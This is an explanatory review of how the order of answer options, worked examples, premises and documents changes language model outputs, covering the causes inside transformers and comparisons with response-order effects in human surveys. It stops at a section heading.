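Reasoning reduced most of the large gaps, including the smallest model's 57-point gap with five solved examples. It left GPT-5.2's gap unchanged without examples and widened it with them. These gaps are averages over many questions, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* showed that reasoning can even out a model's accuracy across answer letters while the model still changes its answers about as often when the options are reordered.

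*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judge models with thinking switched on and off in several bias tests, one of which swapped the order of the answers. Excluding the wordiness test, consistency rose from 83–91% with thinking off to 91–94% with it on. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the judges' written explanations, and most judges became less consistent. On the harder comparisons, though, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B did worse without explanations, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

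Reasoning can also make position bias worse. In July 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported that four models with eight or nine billion parameters showed larger position biases when they explained their reasoning before making an economic choice. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize a preference for a position instead of correcting it. This may happen more easily with choices like these, which depend on attitude to risk, than with exam questions, where working through the problem can lead to the same answer in any order.

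## How do the orders of examples, premises and documents change results?

A model infers the task from all the worked examples it reads, rather than picking one as it does with answer options, so the order of the examples can affect every answer it then gives. With premises and documents, the model has to find the ones it needs.

### Worked examples

In 2021, the order of four examples could determine whether a model did a task well or no better than chance. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film-review snippets, two positive and two negative, in all 24 orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that accuracy on the same task ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters.

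Larger models were more accurate and more consistent on some tasks. Over several sets of examples in many orders, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 78.0% accuracy on film reviews with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, while the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. But in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

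A good order for one model was often a bad order for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05, so an order's rank with one model was almost no help in predicting its rank with the other.

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the effect to recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from the end of the prompt. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test of factual recall with four examples, the model repeated the answers from the first two about 8 percentage points more often than those answers were correct. The excess was about 14 points for the third example and 16 for the fourth.

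Calibration corrects for this bias by measuring it with an empty input. With two examples in the prompt and "N/A" in place of a review, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Calibration divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input. If the model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the calibrated scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative.

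Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. They also found no sequence of labels that worked well across models. If every model favoured the last label, the same sequences should have failed on all of them, so recency can't be the whole explanation.

Most of the bad orders did make a model give one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without any labelled test data. They had the model write its own test inputs, then favoured the orders under which its predicted labels were most evenly spread. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. (The method could mislead on a task where one label really is rare.)

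### Stronger models and more examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effects of reordering examples and replacing them. They tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, using 8 to 28 examples. For each task, they ran ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders of the same set and 2.25 points across sets with the same ordering rule.

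If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of two points implies a gap of about six points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is much less than the 39 points Zhao and colleagues found, though they tried all 24 orders and reported an extreme case.

To produce the remaining effect, a good or bad order must push many answers in the same direction, as a preference for one label would. Each test had 500 questions, so two points is ten questions. If each question reacted to the order independently, that much variation would require 400 questions with a 50–50 chance of a right answer.

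Larger models were usually slightly less sensitive to order. The standard deviation across orders fell from 2.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 for the largest, but Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was less stable than the smaller models in its family. GPT-5 nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders, and its results varied more when the examples were reordered than when they were replaced with different ones.

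Good orders transferred poorly between tasks. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. Within a single classification task, however, trying 16 to 32 orders on practice questions was enough to find one with at least 98% of the best order's accuracy. Those tests started with the examples grouped by label, so each reordering fixed a particular sequence of labels. That may be why a good order carried over to new examples.

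Reordering can also change a model's probabilities without changing many answers. Chlon and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 MMLU questions with eight examples in 16 orders. The standard deviation of the right answer's probability across orders averaged 1.6 percentage points. When they averaged the predictions over all 16 orders, the model got 359 questions wrong, and it had got 319 of those wrong in every order.

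The effect of example order depends on the task as much as on the model. For the two Gemini models in the Facet-Probe audit, the order of examples barely affected results in school mathematics but affected them greatly in programming. Cobbina and Zhou (2025) found in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* that moving the whole block of examples relative to the instructions and the user's message, without reordering the examples, can also change both predictions and accuracy substantially.

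### Do models treat examples as exchangeable?

Examples drawn at random from one stable source are exchangeable, so an ideal predictor would ignore their order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Under this property, a predictor's forecasts shouldn't change, on average, when it is given extra data generated from its own forecasts.

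Take the coin from earlier, which has shown three heads and a tail, so that the next flip is heads with probability 2/3. If the forecaster imagines heads, the forecast for the flip after that rises to 5/7. If the forecaster imagines tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighted by how likely each imagined flip is, the forecasts average

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23,$$

exactly where they started. Now suppose a model reacts too strongly to the latest flip and moves to 0.80 after heads and 0.50 after tails. Its average becomes 0.70, so it has gained three points of confidence in heads without seeing anything new.

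Every exchangeable predictor passes this test, so a failure proves that a model's predictions aren't exchangeable, though a pass doesn't prove that they are. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. The models passed over short runs of imagined data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company with results for 50 of 100 trial patients that uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model isn't exchangeable, the conclusion may depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

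Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail such tests, but measure how much the failures worsen predictions, using the extra surprise at the outcome, in bits. Suppose the right forecast is 2/3, and a model gives 0.60 in half the orders and 0.73 in the other half. The forecasts differ by 13 percentage points, but the extra surprise averages only about 0.014 bits per prediction. On this measure, a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as an ideal one.

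A low average loss is less reassuring to someone who acts on a single prediction. Moving a forecast from 49% to 51% adds almost no loss in bits, but it reverses any decision with a threshold at 50%.

Training on exchangeable data can make a model depend very little on input order, even with an ordinary architecture. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer with a causal mask and rotary encoding on ten million synthetic sequences, each made up of several datasets. The network had to infer what the datasets had in common and use this to predict new points in the last one. The researchers then reordered the datasets, or the points within them, ten ways for each of 60 test cases.

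The average divergence between predictions for different orders was at most 0.0002, which corresponds to about one percentage point when the probability is near 50%. The predictions' average divergence from the ideal answer was 0.005, at least 25 times as large. The design doesn't guarantee this stability, and Zhu and colleagues checked it in only one setting, but the result suggests that a model with a causal mask and position encoding doesn't have to depend heavily on order.

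### Premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) built logic problems from made-up words, with facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to prove a given conclusion, and only a completely valid proof counted as correct. Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and some problems also included 5 or 10 irrelevant rules.

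The forward order lists the rules in the order the proof uses them. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely another order matches it. τ is the share of rule pairs in forward order minus the share in reverse order, so it is 1 for the forward order and −1 for the backward order. Swapping the first two of four rules leaves five of the six pairs in forward order, which gives τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With 12 rules, none of them irrelevant, the share of valid proofs was as follows.

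| Model | Forward, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Backward, τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best with the rules in forward order, which follows the proof, and the gap between this and other orders widened with longer proofs and with irrelevant rules. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, got steadily worse as the rules moved away from forward order. But GPT-4 Turbo did worst when the rules were mostly in forward order and better when they were fully reversed, perhaps because a reversed list suits a proof that works back from the conclusion.

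The errors help explain why rule order matters. The models tended to apply rules in the order they read them, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented a fact that made it apply. Invented facts invalidated 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs in the forward order and 30% in the backward order. Shuffling the rules also led models to declare a provable conclusion unprovable. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in about half of its attempts.

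Chen and colleagues then reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, leaving the final question in place. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These drops probably overstate the effect of random reordering, because the researchers wrote the new versions with the help of a program that searched for orders on which a model failed.

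Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to understand. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, gets home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The text mentions only afterwards that he lost ten bills on the way home, so the reader has to reconstruct the order of events, which hasn't changed. The right answer is 240 bills, but a model subtracted ten $5 bills at the end and answered 290.

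### Stable answers with order-dependent representations

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs that models can store the same information differently when its order changes, even if they answer correctly in every order. The study tested 16 models with one to eight billion parameters. A typical problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asks for G(F(3)), which is −2 in any order. Tao used 100 problems in each of three settings, with 10 to 16 rules per problem, and presented every problem in the same 50 orders.

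For each prompt, Tao averaged the model's internal vectors over all tokens, before the model began to answer. The measure of interest compares how far apart the orders are with how much the problems differ within one order:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\text{variance between the averages of the orders}}{\text{average variance within an order}}.$$

Suppose the vectors were single numbers, and two problems gave 1 and 3 in one order and 5 and 7 in another. The averages for the two orders are 2 and 6, so the variance between them is 4. The variance within each order is 1, so the separation is 4. If both orders gave 1 and 3, the separation would be zero.

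More accurate models separated the orders more clearly. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three settings. The 0.62 correlation, for problems with three-step chains, fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size.

A model's internal state can depend on the order of the rules even when its answer does not, because many different internal states can lead to the same output. For example, if the state were a pair of numbers, one holding the result of the calculation and the other a trace of the order, the answer could depend on the result alone. Tracking each rule's position may even help a model look up the rule it needs next.

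Tao's correlation doesn't show that it does. Many of the models are related, and separation can rise because a model represents different problems more similarly, not because it represents the orders more distinctly. Tao also averages accuracy over orders, so unlike Chen and colleagues' experiment, the result doesn't show how much a bad order lowers accuracy or whether answers to individual problems are stable across orders.

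Order can also affect a model's output when the answer stays the same. *Tampered ML*, the test with planted flaws in research studies, examined cases that a model judged correctly in both orders. The order often changed the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. In several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, reasoning length differed with order even when confidence was the same. Because confidence can change, a program that passes low-confidence answers to a person could treat the same case differently depending on the order.

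### Moving the relevant document

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models find a useful document equally well wherever it appears in a list. They used 2,655 real questions from Google users. Each prompt contained one Wikipedia passage with the answer and several others that a search system ranked as relevant but that did not contain the answer. They varied the position of the answer passage and kept the others in order of relevance. The table gives accuracy with 20 documents.

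| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the U-shaped curve the paper is known for, with primacy and recency effects: it was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the input. With the answer in the middle, it did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no documents. The curve was much shallower for Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B, so the size of the effect already varied widely between models in 2023.

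*HELMET* (2024) later placed the evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for Liu and colleagues' 20 documents. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, they often found it more easily in the middle than at the start, so the start was no longer a reliable place for it.

In their 2026 study of position bias, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document design with 500 questions per language. These are the percentage-point gaps between the best and worst of five positions.

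| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The comparable gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 22 points. Most of the newer models still show a mild U shape, and DeepSeek's models have flatter curves with thinking switched on. GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions. Some of that gap may be chance, since scores at five positions will usually differ even if position has no effect.

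The new test is also easier, because Li and colleagues filled the list with random documents instead of relevant-looking ones. When Liu and colleagues tried random documents earlier, their models became more accurate but still did worse when the document with the answer was in the middle. The easier test may therefore explain part of the improvement, but probably not all.

### Shuffling all the documents

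Moving only the relevant document tests whether a model reacts to that document's position, but can't detect whether it reacts to the order of the others. Shuffling the whole list varies both. With 20 documents, the relevant one has 20 possible positions, while the list has 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

The curve of accuracy against the right document's position predicts the average accuracy over random orders, if the order of the other documents makes little difference. Interpolating between the five positions for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives an average of about 59%, so accuracy was about 17 points higher with the right document first than it would be with a random order. The curve doesn't predict how many individual answers change when the documents are shuffled.

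Liu and colleagues also shuffled the irrelevant passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy still followed a U shape across answer positions, but it fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end. This suggests that the models had relied a little on the convention that search results are listed from most to least relevant.

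Chlon and colleagues reordered all the evidence passages for 3,059 questions, each of which had 3 to 60 passages. Predictions varied more between orders when there were more passages. Using a single order instead of averaging over orders lowered the typical probability of a correct token by about 10% in Qwen2.5 7B and about 1% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models are of similar size, so size alone doesn't determine how much the order of evidence matters. Facet-Probe's tests with shuffled passages show that newer models are still sensitive to their order.

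### Longer generated text

Order effects are harder to measure in a summary than in a short answer, because a summary's emphasis can change without the summary becoming wrong. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5 mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model summarize 500 or 1,000 public comments on a topic, then tested whether a comment's position in the list affected ratings of how well the summary represented it. Neither model showed a consistent trend from the beginning of the list to the end.

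This is good news for people whose comments come late in the list, but the result is an average. Shuffling the comments could still change how much weight a summary gives each one, even if no position is favoured overall. Testing for that requires comparing summaries of the same comments in different orders. Facet-Probe made this kind of comparison for written answers about mixed text and images.

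### Which effects shrink with capability?

The large average losses caused by input order have shrunk the most. Reordering four examples no longer swings stronger models between chance and near-perfect accuracy on simple classification, and a relevant document in the middle of a short English list is now only slightly harder for them to use. In Chen and colleagues' tests, premise order also hurt the models that reasoned better less, but all four models tested are now old, so the size of that effect in current frontier models is uncertain.

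Other effects persist. Good example orders still don't transfer between tasks, gaps between positions remain larger in some languages than in English, and reordering can still change many results on harder tasks such as programming. Reordering also still changes capable models' individual answers, stated confidence and amount of reasoning, even where their average accuracy barely changes.

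## Why does a language model depend on input order?

We can prove mathematically where order enters a transformer's computation. Explaining why a trained model favours, say, the first option over the last is harder, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Attention without a mask or positions

For each token $i$, an attention step computes three vectors from the token's current vector: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. One token's query and another's key determine how well the two match, and the value is what a token passes on. The result for token $i$ is

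$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vectors. The formula uses the contents of the tokens and nothing else, which is why attention alone is equivariant. The network's other operations treat every token separately, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out. A whole stack of such layers is therefore equivariant, and the vector of a final token stays the same however the tokens before it are arranged.

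Suppose two elements have values 1 and 3, a question token after them has value 0, and every token attends equally to all three. One layer then turns every value into (1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 4/3, whichever element comes first.

### What the causal mask adds

Under a causal mask, each token averages only itself and the tokens before it.

| | 1 first | 3 first |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 3, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| After one layer | 1, 2, 4/3 | 3, 2, 4/3 |
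| After two layers | 1, 3/2, 13/9 | 3, 5/2, 19/9 |

After one layer, the question token has the same value in both orders, because it has averaged the same three numbers. But the elements' values now depend on their order, since the first keeps its own value and the second is averaged with the first. In the next layer, the question token averages these new values and ends up at 13/9 in one order and 19/9 in the other. A causal mask can therefore make the output depend on order even without any position encoding.

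In terms of the original values, the question token now gives a weight of 11/18 to the first element, 5/18 to the second and 2/18 to itself. The first element has the most influence because it reaches the question token both directly and through the second element. With ten layers, the first element's weight would be 99.8%.

A causal mask can also reveal exact positions. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues proved this in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) for models that begin every text with a special start token. In their construction, one component of each token's vector is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. If the token at position t attends equally to itself and every earlier token, its average for that component is 1/t, which the feed-forward step can turn into t. Later layers can then compute distances between tokens.

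This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns in trained models and found that the patterns in models without position encoding were most similar to those in models with a learned adjustment for distance. This similarity does not show how models without position encoding keep track of position.

Some order information is present even before training. According to *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), Chi and colleagues showed that the vectors in a freshly initialized causal network vary less at later positions. This is expected because later tokens average over more of the text.

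### What rotary encoding adds

RoPE rotates queries and keys so that position affects a match only through the distance between the two tokens. If a query and a key have length 1 and point the same way before rotation, and RoPE adds ten degrees per position, their match is 0.98 for neighbouring tokens, 0.87 at a distance of three, 0.5 at six and 0 at nine, so nearby tokens have an advantage.

That advantage depends on how the vectors point before rotation. If the key starts 30 degrees away from the query in the right direction, the match is best at a distance of three, and closer tokens match less well. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise concludes for the general formula that RoPE can produce a position bias but doesn't have to favour either recent or early tokens.

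With RoPE, position affects the match between two tokens only through the distance between them, but models that use it can still tell absolute positions apart. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace most of this to the causal mask. Under the mask, the denominator in the attention formula has five terms for the fifth token and fifty for the fiftieth, so the same match yields a different weight. When they removed the mask from trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the effect of absolute position on attention fell to 9–35% of its original size. The effect was concentrated in the first 25 tokens, so it probably matters little for a list deep inside a long prompt.

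Much of the remaining effect comes from the first token, which under a causal mask can attend only to itself, so the signal it sends forward doesn't depend on any other token. Replacing the start token's vector in a Llama model removed 40% of the remaining effect at the earliest positions. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers didn't retrain the models, so the altered networks ran in a way they had never been trained for.

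### Do the mask and RoPE pull in opposite directions?

Wang and colleagues propose that the mask generally favours distant content and RoPE generally favours nearby content. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which held the answer, then repeated the test with the documents unable to attend to each other. The difference in accuracy between the two tests was mostly larger when the answer was near the beginning, which they attribute to the mask. With the documents isolated, the model generally did better when the answer came late, which they attribute to RoPE, although the last position didn't fit the pattern.

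Isolating the documents is another intervention, but a crude one, because it also stops the model from comparing them. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be unrelated to a preference for early text. Wang and colleagues present the opposing tendencies as a hypothesis.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze networks made only of attention layers with bounded weights. They prove that, under a causal mask, the influence on every token comes increasingly from the first token as layers are added, and in the limit entirely from it. As in the numerical example, this happens because early tokens reach later ones by more routes. In three layers, a token one place back has three routes to the current token, and a token five places back has 21.

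A preference for nearby tokens works against this. With a fixed penalty $m$ per token of distance and $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts the routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Their product peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. For $m=0.8$, the peak is fewer than two places back in a model with three layers and about 33 places back in one with 41.

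Wu and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for RoPE, but they assume that queries and keys nearly line up before rotation and that the model uses only slow rotations. Under those assumptions, RoPE favors nearby tokens only weakly. The slowest rotation is typically about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, which lowers the score of a perfectly matched query and key by only 0.5% over 1,000 tokens. The proof is consistent with the hypothesis about the mask and RoPE, but it doesn't establish that every trained head behaves this way.

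The theory also predicts that in a model with dozens of layers, the first token will far outweigh everything else, but this doesn't happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this with residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's old vector instead of replacing it. If each layer in the numerical example keeps 90% of a token's old value and takes 10% from attention, then after ten layers the question token gives a weight of about 30% to the first element, 19% to the second and 50% to itself. The middle token now has the least influence, as in the U-shaped curve.

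They prove that, if attention patterns shift steadily with position, the mask moves influence towards early tokens while stronger residual connections move it towards recent ones. Position encodings that favour recent tokens do the same. (With infinitely many layers, the first token still wins unless attention's share shrinks fast enough from layer to layer.)

Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared their predictions with the measured influence of each input token in ten trained models on up to three collections of text. On average, the predicted influence was misplaced by 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for a theory that omits residual connections. They also changed the strength of attention in six models, and the direction of the resulting change matched the theory in all 24 comparisons.

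That is good evidence about how information flows through trained networks. It is less direct evidence about the accuracy of answers, because a token can influence the output without improving it, and the paper leaves the link to accuracy for future work. The theory also uses a balance between attention and residual connections taken from trained models, so it already includes some effects of training.

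### What architecture leaves to training

A mask and a position encoding let a model's output depend on input order but don't require it to. With suitable weights, the same architecture can ignore order, and the small causal transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained on exchangeable data came close to doing so.

Architecture alone also does not determine which position a model prefers. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen 1.5 models as judges, the four-billion-parameter version was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter version was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time, respectively. Both are causal transformers, but the comparison is only correlational, since they differ in more than their training, and having more layers could itself favour earlier text.

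Experiments that vary the training data give a clearer answer. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query. The networks had to label the query by finding an item of the same class. Wu and colleagues controlled where the matching item appeared in training, then tested the networks on new classes.

When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks tended to favour early positions, and more layers strengthened this tendency. When the item was always in one place, networks with RoPE learned to favour that place, whether it was first, in the middle or last. When it was either first or last, they did best at both ends and worst in the middle. No other condition produced a U-shaped curve.

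Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the beginning but not the end. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the mask imitates a position encoding. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who proved only that suitable weights exist. Their construction also uses a start token and a feed-forward step after attention, whereas the networks in this experiment had no start token and no feed-forward steps between attention layers.

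Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in larger networks. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items.

| Training task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Recall the whole list in any order | Usually started from the beginning |
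| Recall the last one to seven items | Recalled items near the end best |
| Both | GPT-2 models recalled the middle worst |

Llama recalled almost everything even when trained on both tasks, but it tended to start from either end of the list. The training data can therefore produce recency directly, while the preference for the beginning arose from a task that treated all positions equally. That preference seems to need one-way processing. An older type of network that reads from left to right also showed it, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did not. (T5 differs from the other networks in more than its mask, so this comparison is weaker than a test that changes the mask alone.)

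The same study tested the effect of disrupting attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the advantage of early items and impaired recall of the whole list in GPT-2, but had no significant effect on recalling the last few items. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. This suggests that the sinks help produce the advantage of early items in these models, and that removing them to reduce position bias can also impair recall.

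In ready-made language models, the evidence about the effect of training is mostly correlational. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found primacy in every model tested but recency in only some. Recency also differed between two versions of the Pythia models that were trained differently. Wu and colleagues say the position bias of natural language itself remains unclear, so nobody can yet calculate how much of a commercial model's bias comes from its training data.

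All of these accounts concern average preferences for positions. They don't predict which option a model will choose when two are nearly tied.

### Can a causal transformer restore a standard order?

A model could remove order dependence by internally putting the elements into a standard order before answering. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier version of this task. The input contains a shuffled sequence and an explicit description of the shuffle, and the network has to reproduce the original sequence in its internal vectors.

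The theorem covers causal transformers made only of attention layers. For any number of layers, any weights and any shuffle that changes the order, there is at least one sequence that, when shuffled, does not appear in its original order in any block of the network's internal vectors.

The proof relies on the fact that a token can't use information from later tokens. Suppose the original sequence is A, B, C and the network receives C, A, B in positions 4 to 6, after three tokens that describe the shuffle. To restore the sequence in three consecutive positions by position 6, the network must write A at position 4 or earlier. But A first appears at position 5, so position 4 can't contain it for every possible A.

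Without a causal mask, the obstacle disappears and two layers are enough. Two layers are also enough with the mask if the input ends with one blank token per element, because the network can write the restored sequence there. In an experiment with ten elements, a trained two-layer network with the mask did no better than guessing, while one without it was almost perfect.

The theorem doesn't imply that a causal transformer's answers must depend on order. Restoring the original order is sufficient for invariance, as Alur and colleagues note, but it isn't necessary. Invariance only requires the answer to be the same at the end of the prompt, where the final token can attend to every element. In the numerical example, one causal layer gave the question token the value 4/3 in both orders without sorting the elements.

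The theorem also does not rule out sorting once a model starts to write. Each token it generates comes after the whole prompt, so the model can list the options alphabetically before choosing one. Alur and colleagues conjecture that generating extra tokens after the prompt may be part of the reason why written reasoning helps, even when those tokens carry no meaning.

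## Do language models show the order effects found in human surveys?

People's answers also change with the order of the options. Survey researchers have measured this for decades, usually with split-ballot experiments, in which two groups of respondents get the same question with the options in different orders. The order effect is the difference between the groups' totals.

### How order affects people

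The General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey of American adults, included an experiment on response order in 1984. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse. These are the results for the three qualities at each end of the card.

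| Quality | Place, standard / reversed | Chosen, standard card | Chosen, reversed card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 / 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries to succeed | 2 / 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Honest | 3 / 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Considerate | 11 / 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Curious about how things work | 12 / 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Good student | 13 / 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

All six were more popular near the top of the card. Honesty came first in both groups, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. Interviewers also asked for the three least important qualities, and there the order had almost no effect, perhaps because respondents now knew the list and had three fewer items to consider. (People who got the standard card had more education on average, which probably made the effects look smaller.)

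One explanation is satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Someone who reads down a card and takes the first acceptable options will favour options near the top. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before, so respondents have the most time to think about the last option, which should produce a recency effect.

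Memory could also matter, because people recall the beginning and end of a spoken list better than the middle. If so, options at both ends of a long spoken list should have an advantage, but order should have no effect when the list is short or stays in view on a card. Forgetting the options therefore can't explain the 1984 result. Satisficing also predicts larger effects among people who find the question harder. In 1984, all six qualities in the table showed a significant effect among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, but only one did among people with more education and larger vocabularies. Part of that difference is due to the sizes of the two groups.

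These explanations don't reliably predict when each effect appears. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, described the conditions as poorly specified and many findings as apparently inconsistent. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), recency effects have appeared in surveys more often than primacy effects, and the effects are generally modest.

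A model's bias towards either the first or the last option can be called human-like, because people tend to favour the first option when they read a list on a card and the last when they hear it over the telephone. Unless researchers choose the human comparison in advance, they can describe almost any position bias as human-like.

### Group totals and individual answers

In a split-ballot experiment, each person sees only one order, so the results don't show how many people would have answered differently had they seen the other. A language model can answer the same question in both orders.

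| | Yes, reversed order | No, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, original order | 45 | 15 |
| No, original order | 15 | 25 |

Sixty say yes in each order, so a split-ballot experiment would find no order effect, yet 30 of the 100 changed their answer.

More generally, let p and q be the shares of two comparable groups that choose some option. The share of people for whom the order decides whether they choose it lies between

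$$|p-q|\quad\text{and}\quad \min(p+q,\;2-p-q).$$

Ignoring sampling error, between 16.3% and 36.5% of respondents would choose good manners on one card but not the other. "Good sense and sound judgment", fifth on one card and ninth on the other, got 38.6% and 40.8%. Although those totals are almost equal, the share of people who would choose it on only one card could be anywhere from 2.2% to 79.4%.

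A model with a flip rate of 30% is therefore not necessarily twice as sensitive as humans who show a 16-point difference between orders. A fair comparison gives each order to half of the simulated respondents and compares the totals. Measuring a human flip rate would require asking the same people twice. Because they might remember their first answer or change it for other reasons, the study would also need a control in which the order stays the same.

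### The first comparisons with models

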